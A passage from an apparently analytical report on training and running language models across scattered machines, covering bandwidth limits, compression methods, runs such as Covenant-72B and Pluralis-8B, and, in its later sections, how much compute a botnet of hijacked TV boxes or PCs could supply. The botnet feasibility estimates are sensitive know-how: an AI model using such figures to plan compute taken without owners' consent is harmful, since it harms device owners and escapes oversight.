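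Ryabinin and colleagues also explained why the method suits large models, using what they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two tables of n by n numbers takes about n³ multiplications, but each table contains only n² numbers. In a language model, doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations for each token and quadruples the computing, so a machine spends more time computing for every byte it sends. They report that some of the larger models can train at full speed over connections of a few hundred Mb/s. Splitting the work inside each layer over 500 Mb/s would be practical only for layers more than 65,536 numbers wide, about nine times as wide as Kimi K2's.

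The example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers shows how far this is from a home connection. At 16 bytes per parameter, each layer takes 14 GB, so a gaming GPU with 24 GB can hold only one, and one copy of the model needs 80 such machines. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 5.25 billion per token for one layer. A GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second could therefore process about 3,800 tokens per second.

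For each token, the machine has to send 16 KB of activations forwards and a gradient of the same size backwards. At 3,800 tokens per second, this requires an upload speed of 1 Gb/s. At 57 Mb/s, the machine can send the data for only about 220 tokens per second, so the GPU would be idle 94% of the time. Latency matters much less than in inference, because a machine can work on other pieces of text while it waits.

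Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, therefore compresses the activations. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so compression errors add up. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids these errors by changing the model instead of rounding its output. Each layer in a language model adds its result to its input. If every layer's result is restricted to the same small part of the available space, the sum stays there too. A machine could then send about 80 numbers instead of a list of 8,192 activations, and the next machine could rebuild the full list exactly. The gradients sent back shrink in the same way.

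Ramasinghe and colleagues report up to 100 times less traffic. They trained models with billions of parameters on low-end GPUs over connections as slow as 80 Mb/s, and the models learned as quickly as those split over a 100 Gb/s data-centre network. In the worked example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the upload to 10 Mb/s, which almost any home connection can carry, and would keep the GPUs busy all the time. It is uncertain whether the restriction harms much larger models.

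Even at full speed, a chain of 80 machines would need more than eight years to train on a trillion tokens. Many chains would have to work in parallel on different text and combine their updates with a method like SparseLoCo. This would bring back the traffic from exchanging updates, but each machine would only have to exchange the update for its own layer, 1/80 of the total.

### Leaving the training to a central cluster

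Home machines can also help with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, without updating any weights. A model writes many answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and a trainer changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. Home machines can write the answers, which is ordinary inference. Epoch AI notes that writing answers takes more GPU time than the training step because memory speed limits it.

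Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which people's Macs generate answers that a central cluster uses to train the model. The cluster sends out new weights, the Macs send back text, and the Macs don't need to contact each other. Home connections stall without warning, so the Macs don't wait for each other or for the latest weights. In this kind of training, answers from weights two to five steps old are usually good enough.

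The text takes little bandwidth to send, but each machine has to download new weights regularly. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which takes about 7 minutes to download on an average American connection. This division of labour avoids almost all of the bandwidth problem of training, but somebody still has to own the cluster.

### What it costs in quality

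Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. Averaging discards more as the number of nodes and the time between exchanges increase. Sarfi and colleagues measured both effects with the 512-million-parameter model, which reached a loss of 2.69 in ordinary training. For SparseLoCo, the table shows the best result among several message sizes.

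| Local steps per round | DiLoCo, 8 nodes | DiLoCo, 32 nodes | SparseLoCo, 8 nodes | SparseLoCo, 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.82 | 3.02 |

A model a third of the size, trained the ordinary way on a third of the text, reached 2.91. With 32 nodes and 100 local steps, both methods did worse, so most of the extra computing was wasted.

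Longer rounds also save less traffic than expected, because each message has to be larger. In tests with eight nodes, SparseLoCo worked best when it sent 3% of the values after every 15 local steps, or 25% after every 100. The larger messages were about eight times the size and were sent about one-seventh as often, so total traffic hardly changed. Covenant-72B sent 1.6% of the values every 30 steps, which was sparser than the best settings in these small tests, so the run may have given up some quality for speed.

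Training with many local steps seems to hurt larger models less. With 16 nodes and 50 local steps, a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.87 with DiLoCo and 2.80 with SparseLoCo, compared with a baseline of 2.69. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the losses were 2.37 and 2.36, compared with a baseline of 2.34.

Epoch AI used results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) to estimate how much computing is wasted when training is spread across nodes. Going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduced it by the same factor, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to train a model of the same quality.

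Rahman built a more detailed model of these losses. It multiplies the computing that the nodes actually do by an efficiency factor

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

where each part is 1 if nothing is lost:

- η_H is the loss from training alone for H steps. It equals 1 − a · log₁₀(H), where a shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, a is about 0.05, so 50 local steps leave about 0.91.
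- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs.
- η_act is the loss from compressing activations. It applies only when several nodes share one copy of the model.

A further factor, χ, accounts for models of the wrong size. For a given amount of computing, there is a best ratio of training text to parameters, around 20 tokens per parameter in Sarfi and colleagues' tests. Nodes with little memory can only hold a model too small for the computing available, so they train it on far more text than it can use well.

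The table shows the cheapest set-ups Rahman found for five amounts of training compute, counted in operations after the η losses. It assumes 100 Mb/s connections, 100 ms latency and nodes no more powerful than 16 H100s. The last column, η × χ, is the useful share of the nodes' work.

| Training compute | Nodes | Parameters | η | χ | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | 78% |
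| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek v3) | 7 | 160 billion | 0.60 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, estimated) | 101 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5% |

The hardware for the third row would cost $30.7 million, about three times as much as in a single data centre. Each node has 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and would cost roughly $900,000, so only the connections in this model resemble those of a home. A compressed update for 160 billion parameters is about 4 GB, which takes nearly 6 minutes to upload at 100 Mb/s and almost an hour at 10 Mb/s, so latency makes no real difference.

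The lower rows are extrapolations. Sarfi and colleagues' tests stop at 32 nodes, with a model of half a billion parameters, and Covenant-72B never averaged more than 20 updates at once. Rahman calls the extrapolations typically pessimistic, and they predict lower efficiency than Epoch AI's. At 34 nodes, Epoch AI's rule gives an efficiency of 0.50, while Rahman's model gives about 0.40 when counting only the loss from averaging. Rahman's total efficiency at 625 nodes is 0.15, slightly below what Epoch AI's rule gives at 10,000.

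## What have distributed training runs achieved, and on what machines?

Rahman's simulated runs use nodes with up to 16 H100s, and the largest real training runs over the internet have used similar machines. In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, each node was a server with at least eight data-centre GPUs, and at most 20 servers contributed at a time. Pluralis has trained models with billions of parameters on participants' gaming GPUs, but those runs were much smaller. In the best-documented one, the company itself supplied about half the computing power.

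The table lists runs that trained a language model from scratch.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Nodes | Time spent computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14, each with eight H100s | 82% | slightly below Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – | below INTELLECT-1 |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | over 1,700 GPUs in total | – | early test of Pluralis' method |
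| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 16.9 on average, each with at least eight B200s | 94.5% | close to Llama 2 70B |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis, one GPU each | GPUs busy 54% of the time | loss slightly above a data-centre run |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | – | – | test of new software |

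### Runs on servers with eight GPUs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. The nodes averaged their changes every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers, which cut the traffic by a factor of 400. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, the company expected each exchange to take less than a minute after about 40 minutes of training, so that the GPUs would be computing 98% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report that each round of the actual run took 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

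Slow connections could explain the difference. To average an update of 10 GB, each node had to send about 20 GB, which takes 40 seconds at Prime Intellect's target speed of 4 Gb/s. If the transfer took the whole 8.3 minutes, the nodes averaged only about 320 Mb/s. An average American home connection would need 47 minutes to upload the same data, longer than the computing phase.

INTELLECT-1 scored slightly lower than Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta had trained on twice as much text. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained around the same time with about as much computing. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that distributing the training reduced quality only slightly.

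Consilience 40B came from Nous Research, another company that develops training over the internet. Its nodes exchanged data after every step but sent only the most significant part of each update. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a further step for the network behind the run, in which nodes send only the sign and position of each selected value, shrinking the messages by more than a factor of three.

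Consilience scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, although it has four times as many parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question, it got 24%, which is no better than guessing. These scores may be weak evidence about the training method, because they tested a checkpoint from the first run while the project was still under way. The training text also included other languages and code, which these English tests barely measure.

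Both projects accepted only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone with at least eight B200s join. Participants needed that much hardware because each trained a full copy of the model, and training 72.7 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes about 1.2 TB of memory. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming GPU with 24 GB could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

At least 70 participants contributed during the run. In an average round, 24.4 of them submitted an update and the checking system accepted 16.9. The 94.5% in the table accounts only for time nodes spent waiting for each other, not for discarded updates. If every participant did the same amount of work, about 30% of the computing went into discarded updates. Some of this loss was deliberate, because the run kept spare participants on hand.

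Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so the run's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 80 days without interruptions. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team stretched the training schedule. Late in the run, when the model stopped improving, the team reduced the outer step size from 1 to 0.65.

### What Covenant-72B's scores mean

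Lidin and colleagues tested all the models with the same software and gave them no worked examples beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last row is the simple average.

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 7B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
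| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 41.7 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 61.3 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B is about level with K2, a model from the LLM360 project that was trained in a data centre and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It is slightly behind Llama 2 70B, which scored higher on five of the seven tests but was trained on about twice as much text.

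Covenant-72B is comparable to Llama 2, a good open model from 2023. That is a good result for a model trained over the internet, but it doesn't show that scattered servers can match current models. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, one-seventh of what DeepSeek v3 took.

It also isn't clear how much of the result comes from the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models differ in their training text, tokenizers and settings. Covenant-72B learned from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, and finished with a short phase on higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues say this phase raised the scores on the harder tests. Better text could therefore have hidden some loss of quality from the distributed method. To measure that loss, somebody would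 have to train the same model on the same text in a data centre, which would cost about as much as the original run.

### Training on volunteers' GPUs

Pluralis splits the model by layers, so each participant holds only one stage of a chain. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports that the Node0-7.5B run used over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world, some on connections of only 80 Mb/s. Not all of them were in people's homes. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, explains how to join the run with a rented GPU and lists data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100 among the options.

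Node0's connections were unreliable. The nodes holding the same stage had to average their updates, and in some cases a node reached only 10% of the others. Pluralis let training continue and periodically averaged a small part of the weights to keep the copies from diverging. The software also gave new machines work first to measure their speed, so the whole network slowed down whenever slow machines kept joining and leaving. Pluralis fixed this by moving new machines to the back of the queue. The run processed 37 billion tokens, which for a model of this size takes about 1/300 of the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

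The next run, Pluralis-8B, is the closest that anyone has come to training a sizeable model on home hardware, at least among runs with detailed public records. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe it in detail. It began on 14 May 2026 and lasted 40 days. Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps on its own nodes and then let others join. The model had seven stages, and a node held one of them on a single GPU:

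| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis' nodes | Contributors' nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | none |
| Five middle stages | 4 each | 4 each | about 12 each |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | none |

### How much the volunteers contributed

The whole network had a rated speed of about 39,700 trillion operations per second. The first and last stages, which only Pluralis ran, accounted for 30% of this. Pluralis also ran a quarter of the nodes in the middle stages. The company supplied 48% of the total if these nodes were as fast as the average middle-stage node, or 56% if they were as fast as its nodes in the first and last stages. Pluralis' public dashboard showed the company's share at 92% on 19 May, when contributors had just begun to join.

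The volunteers probably did less than half of the computing. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 41 texts of 4,096 tokens, and every text had to pass through every stage. Contributors averaged about 80 texts a minute each, so the 12 in one stage processed about 16 per second, or 40% of the total. Pluralis' four nodes must have handled the rest. The middle stages hold 20 of the model's 32 layers, so the volunteers did roughly a quarter of the computing for the whole model. Their share may be higher, because the average of 80 gives nodes that stayed briefly as much weight as those that stayed for weeks.

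The run also relied on Pluralis's own nodes to do all the weight averaging, because an unreliable node that dropped out partway through would have left part of the model unaveraged for everyone in the stage. A central service decided who could join and which stage they would hold. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they want later versions to work without those nodes.

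### The contributors' machines

To join Pluralis-8B, a node needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mb/s and a network delay of at most 80 ms. Pluralis excluded most data-centre GPUs to test the system under difficult conditions. Of the 330 nodes, 55% had one of two high-end gaming GPUs, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Another 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card, and 23% had expensive workstation cards.

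Many of these machines weren't ordinary home PCs. The median node had 504 GB of main memory, which is typical of a server, and a download speed of 703 Mb/s, more than twice the American average. Pluralis says in *What is Agora?* that its runs combine GPUs in people's homes with machines from large cloud providers and small operators on GPU marketplaces. The mix shifted towards professional hardware during the run. By late June, L40S and workstation cards made up well over half of the live nodes, and the RTX 4090's share had fallen from 32% to 9%.

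They also stayed online much longer than most home PCs. About 61 contributors were online at any time over five weeks, and nodes joined 669 times, so the average stay was about three days. New nodes also had a long warm-up, because the weights they downloaded were already out of date. A node first spent 400 steps receiving averaged weights without doing any work, then 100 steps processing text without its updates counting. At about 50 seconds per step, this took seven hours. If a home PC were switched off eight hours after joining, its updates would count for only about one hour.

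The internet connection was a smaller obstacle. Pluralis' compression reduced the activations for one text from 671 to about 7 megabits. A contributor processing 80 texts a minute needed about 18 Mb/s to send activations forwards and gradients backwards. Every 20 steps, it also had to send 1.45 gigabits of weights for averaging, which takes 25 seconds at the average American upload speed of 57 Mb/s. An average American home connection could handle both transfers. Avraham and colleagues likewise found that bandwidth above the required minimum did not affect how much work a node did. Nodes with longer delays processed 58 texts a minute, compared with 98 for those with the shortest delays. But nodes with long delays also tended to have different GPUs, so delay may explain only part of the gap.

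### How well the run worked

Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated capacity, 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. Part of the loss comes from the design. A node keeps nothing after the forward pass, so that another can easily replace it, but it then has to repeat the forward pass before the backward pass, which adds about a third to the computing. Pluralis also kept more nodes in the middle stages than it needed, so that the run wouldn't slow down when nodes left.

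The model's final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a data-centre run of the same compressed model on the same text. The data-centre run reached a slightly lower loss but covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression harmed training, because both runs used it.

Around step 40,000, many contributors left at the same time. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn or a cloud provider may have failed. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone stepping in.

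In separate tests with a model of about one billion parameters, the team deliberately made nodes fail during weight averaging. Training slowed noticeably once fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed a round, and it recovered after the faulty nodes left.

More volunteers wouldn't necessarily have helped. Pluralis capped the number of contributors at 60, and 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join succeeded. But the last stage, which ran only on Pluralis' nodes, limited the speed of the whole chain. The company chose not to add nodes there because more copies of a stage drift further apart, and the model would have learned less from each token.

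Pluralis-13B followed in September 2026 as a test of new software. In the earlier run, activations passed between stages through central programs called trainers, but the new software sends them directly between participants. The run processed 62 billion tokens, far fewer than Pluralis-8B.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning avoids most of these difficulties, because the scattered machines only generate answers for a central cluster to train on. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 KB of text, which an average American home connection uploads in 6 ms. By comparison, a participant in Covenant-72B had to upload a 2 GB update. If a machine drops out, the trainer loses only that machine's unfinished answers, whereas a chain of machines stops when one stage is missing.

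INTELLECT-2 was the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI found in its December 2025 review. Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, on answers generated by over 800 nodes. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as training the model on them, so about 80% of the work needed no fast connections.

Prime Intellect raised this share on purpose by discarding answers to problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, since there is nothing to learn from comparing them. The scattered nodes then have to write more answers for each training step, so they do a larger part of the total work.

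Each node still needs enough memory to run the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB, more than any gaming GPU has, although at 4 bits it would fit on one with 24 GB. Larger models have to be split across several machines. In June 2025, Prime Intellect launched SYNTHETIC-2, in which each group of machines ran a model split by layers and generated solutions to more than 20 kinds of tasks. The project produced text for training later models but did not train one itself.

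SYNTHETIC-2 accepted everything from gaming cards to data-centre clusters, and people could also contribute GPUs they rented from Prime Intellect. Its largest model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, holding the weights alone would take at least 14 RTX 4090s. The software grouped machines partly by location to keep the delays between them short. The launch announcement gives no speeds, so SYNTHETIC-2 is better evidence that the method can run than of how fast it is.

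At the time, Prime Intellect wrote that its next step would be another distributed reinforcement learning run, and it expected to train leading reasoning models that way. But Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, and doesn't give a reason. One possible reason is that a company that can afford a cluster gets more out of the same GPUs there, because it doesn't have to deal with slow connections or dishonest participants. Epoch AI similarly expects the largest AI companies to keep building data centres because these are more efficient. Scattered machines are mainly useful to developers who can't get enough GPUs in one place.

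### How fast the runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in distributed training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest runs still used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Computing for those models was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap would shrink fourfold each year if both trends continued. Epoch AI calculated that it would close after about five and a half years, in 2031.

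Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop this growth. INTELLECT-1 sent all the values in each update at 8 bits. Sending a quarter of them at 4 bits would cut the traffic by a factor of eight, enough for a model eight times as large. Since a larger model also needs more text, training it well would take about 64 times as much computing. Epoch AI is less certain that these projects can find enough GPUs. From comparisons with Bitcoin and with Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, it estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. At the current rate, that would take three to six years, and the methods that save bandwidth would still reduce quality somewhat.

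The runs in the table suggest that growth has slowed. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations in 2024, and Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ a little over a year later, roughly eight times as many. Growth of 20 times a year would have brought the total above 10²⁴. The two later Pluralis runs were much smaller: Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² operations and Pluralis-13B about 5 × 10²¹. A few runs can't establish a trend, and one large project could reverse the slowdown. But if distributed runs keep growing about eightfold a year while the largest models grow fivefold, distributed runs would take about 15 years to catch up.

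Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B. It put the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 of that of the largest data centres. Under the settings that Lidin and colleagues report, 17 contributors together processed about 157,000 tokens per second, which implies only about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the lower figure is right, the network was about 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

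## What would a botnet-like pool of machines contain?

The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B projects accepted only machines with powerful GPUs. A botnet is a network of devices that somebody controls through malware without the owners' consent, and it contains whatever devices its operators could get. The best evidence of what those devices are comes from the police forces and companies that take botnets down.

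### The largest recent botnets

On 2 November 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the botnet was used to rent out the boxes' internet connections to strangers, who could use them to hide where their traffic came from. It was also used for advertising fraud. The same malware ran on some karaoke machines, healthcare devices and advertising screens. According to Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet* (2026), the partners' joint announcement, the boxes were in more than 200 countries.

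The table compares XCPE with other networks that police or companies have acted against.

| Network | Devices | Type of device |
|---|---|---|
| XCPE, November 2026 | over 1.3 million | Android TV boxes |
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March 2026 | over 3 million together | TV boxes, video recorders, cameras, routers |
| NetNut, 2026 | at least 2 million | TV boxes, at least in part |
| SocksEscort, February 2026 | about 8,000 | mostly home routers |
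| Glupteba, 2021 | about 1 million | Windows PCs |

The count for the four botnets in the second row comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators used the botnets to flood websites and networks with traffic and knock them offline. The Justice Department gives video recorders, web cameras and routers as examples of the devices. But The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that one of the four, KimWolf, had more than 2 million Android devices, mostly cheap smart TVs and TV boxes, so these were probably the largest group.

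All these counts are rough. Akamai (2026), a network company that helped with the March operation, puts Aisuru and KimWolf at between 1 and 4 million devices. Google says the size of networks like NetNut, which rent out home connections, is extremely challenging to estimate. Some counts are too low. The founder of Synthient, a company that tracks such networks, told Krebs that 1.3 million was a "highly conservative" figure for XCPE. Google expected the takedown to cut off at least 10 million more devices that XCPE's criminal customers had infected separately.

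Other errors make the counts too high, especially when someone adds the counts for different networks. XCPE installed software from several rental services on its boxes, so one box could appear in the count of more than one network. Google has also seen operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* describes an operation that removed millions of devices from another such service, IPIDEA, and some of those devices may also have been in other networks.

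A botnet may have far fewer devices available at one time than it has ever infected. SocksEscort infected 369,000 devices in about 16 years but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026, about 2% of that total, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026).

### What a million TV boxes can compute

Most of these botnets make money from the devices' internet connections, so their operators have little reason to look for powerful hardware. A cheap TV box typically has 2 to 4 GB of memory and a processor like that of an inexpensive phone. At 4 bits per parameter, each of the 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 440 MB, so the box could hold two if its system leaves 1 GB free. Many routers and cameras have less than 512 MB in total, which is too little for even one layer alongside their own software.

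If each box can perform 50 billion operations per second, a plausible figure for this kind of processor, all 1.3 million boxes together would perform 6.5 × 10¹⁶, about as many as 65 H100s. A mid-range gaming card does about 50 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 1,300 gaming PCs would match the botnet's computing power with far fewer connections between machines.

The type of device therefore matters more than the number. Among the networks in the table, only Glupteba consisted of PCs, and even a botnet of PCs would contain many machines without a useful GPU.

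### Graphics memory in ordinary PCs

The best regular data on PC hardware comes from a monthly survey of users' computers by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The table adds up the November 2025 results (Steam, 2025). The last column shows how many layers of the 70-billion-parameter model would fit in a PC's graphics memory if 2 GB were kept for other uses.

| Graphics memory | PCs with at least this much | Layers that fit |
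|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 77% | 9 |
| 8 GB | 67% | 13 |
| 12 GB | 30% | 22 |
| 16 GB | 11% | 32 |
| 24 GB | 3% | 50 |

Each of the six home machines chained together in the section on Petals needs 6 GB of free memory, which an 8 GB card would have. Two thirds of the PCs in the survey meet that requirement, but only 3% have the 24 GB that Pluralis-8B required.

Newer results look better but are harder to interpret. In November 2026, 35% of PCs had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and 2% had 24 GB, according to *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That means at least 75% had 8 GB or more. But the share with 16 GB had fallen by 9 percentage points in a single month, while the shares with 8 and 12 GB had each risen by about 8. IT之家's explanation, that new graphics cards are spreading quickly, is unlikely because millions of people don't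 replace their cards within a month, and certainly not with ones that have less memory.

A change in who answered the survey is a better explanation. Taking part is voluntary, and Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) shows how much the sample can shift. In October 2026, the share of users whose language was Simplified Chinese fell by 9 points, and the share of PCs with 32 GB of main memory fell by 5 points.

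The memory figures may also be wrong. In August 2026, 16 GB was briefly the most common size, at 26%. But the most popular card available with 16 GB was in only 2.4% of PCs, and some of those were the 8 GB version, according to HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*. HotHardware suspects the survey counted main memory that PCs without a separate graphics card share with their built-in graphics. Such a PC could hold many layers, but would typically read them at about an eighth of the speed of a mid-range gaming card. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve has also corrected an error that gave the wrong memory size for some cards. The table above predates that correction, so its percentages could be off by several points.

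Steam's users also differ from the general public because they play games. Office laptops, school computers and most family PCs have only built-in graphics. Steam has well over 100 million monthly users and Windows runs on more than a billion PCs, so roughly one PC in ten belongs to a Steam user. If two thirds of those have at least 8 GB of graphics memory and hardly any other PCs do, about 7% of all PCs could hold a slice as large as the one in the Petals example. Professional workstations and gamers who don't use Steam would raise the figure. A rough estimate of 5% to 15% seems reasonable.

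Main memory is much more plentiful than graphics memory. In the November 2025 survey, 87% of the PCs had at least 16 GB of main memory and 5% had at least 64 GB. A pool that used CPUs instead of graphics cards could include far more machines, but each would take much longer to compute its layers.

### Uptime and upload speed

Routers, cameras and TV boxes usually stay on day and night, but they have the least memory. Gaming PCs have enough memory, but people switch them off or let them go to sleep.

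How long a typical home PC stays on is uncertain, and habits vary widely. A PC that is on for eight hours a day is available a third of the time, compared with 50% in the earlier examples. At that rate, a chain of 20 stages would need about 17 copies of each stage, instead of 10, to have at least one copy of every stage online 98% of the time. The owner is also most likely to be using the PC while it is on, and a modern game can fill the graphics memory.

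By these estimates, about 70,000 of a million PCs would have a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory, and about 23,000 of those would be on at an average moment. If each had 6 GB free, together they would have about 140 TB of free graphics memory. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If 5% of the PCs had such a card and each was on for four hours a day, only about 8,000 would be available at an average moment. If 15% had one and each was on half the time, 75,000 would be available.

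Upload speeds in a botnet are probably similar to those of other home connections. In November 2025, Aisuru and KimWolf launched a 35-second attack of 31.4 terabits per second, according to The Hacker News. Divided among the 1 to 4 million devices that Akamai estimates, that is 8 to 31 Mb/s each. The true speeds were probably higher, because some devices probably didn't take part. The low end of this range is below 20 Mb/s, the slowest home connection that Chen and colleagues consider. At 20 Mb/s, a long prompt would take almost three times as long to send as over an average American connection.

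### Hijacked cryptocurrency mining

Criminals have used other people's PCs for computing before. Glupteba mined cryptocurrency on the machines it infected, according to *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, Google's statement on its 2021 action against the botnet. iTnews' *Google cleans up after Glupteba malware botnet* reports that it had infected about a million Windows computers and also stole passwords and redirected internet traffic. Mining was only one of several ways to earn money from the machines, so the case shows that a botnet can deliver some computing power, but not how much.

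Mining is also much easier to spread over scattered machines than running a language model. A miner looks for a number that, combined with a block of recent transactions, produces a result below a certain limit, and can find one only by trying a huge number of candidates. A coordinator sends each machine a short description of the block and a different range of numbers to try, and the machine reports back only when it finds one that works.

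Each exchange between a mining machine and the coordinator takes a few kilobytes at most, so even a very slow connection is enough. The machines don't depend on each other, so if one disappears, the others carry on and the coordinator loses only the guesses that machine would have made. Checking a reported number takes a single calculation, whereas checking a language model's answer means running the whole model again. A PC with little memory can also take part in some kinds of mining, because no machine has to store hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

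### What volunteers have achieved

Folding@home, a project that simulates protein movement to help find new drugs, shows how much computing power ordinary people's machines can supply. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Epoch AI notes was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time.

Participation peaked in the spring of 2020, when the project began to study the new coronavirus. Hundreds of thousands of people joined within weeks, many of them with gaming PCs, and some companies contributed spare servers. As public attention moved on, the network shrank to a small fraction of its peak within a few years. A botnet doesn't depend on device owners' interest in a cause, but it can also shrink suddenly when they replace their devices or the police seize the servers that control it.

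Epoch AI calculates that a network running at Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. This figure is optimistic for a language model because it assumes that the volunteers would have stayed at peak strength for 100 days and that their machines would never have waited for each other. The GPUs in Pluralis-8B were busy only about half the time, and in Rahman's simulations a run on this scale wasted about 90% of its computing.

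Folding@home avoided these losses because it split its work into pieces, called work units, that each computer could process alone. A server sent each volunteer the positions of a protein's atoms and instructions for simulating a short stretch of movement. The volunteer's computer ran the simulation for hours and sent back the result. If no result arrived by the deadline, the server gave the same unit to somebody else. One unit often continued from the end of another, but the project ran thousands of simulations side by side, so a delay in one didn't hold up the rest.

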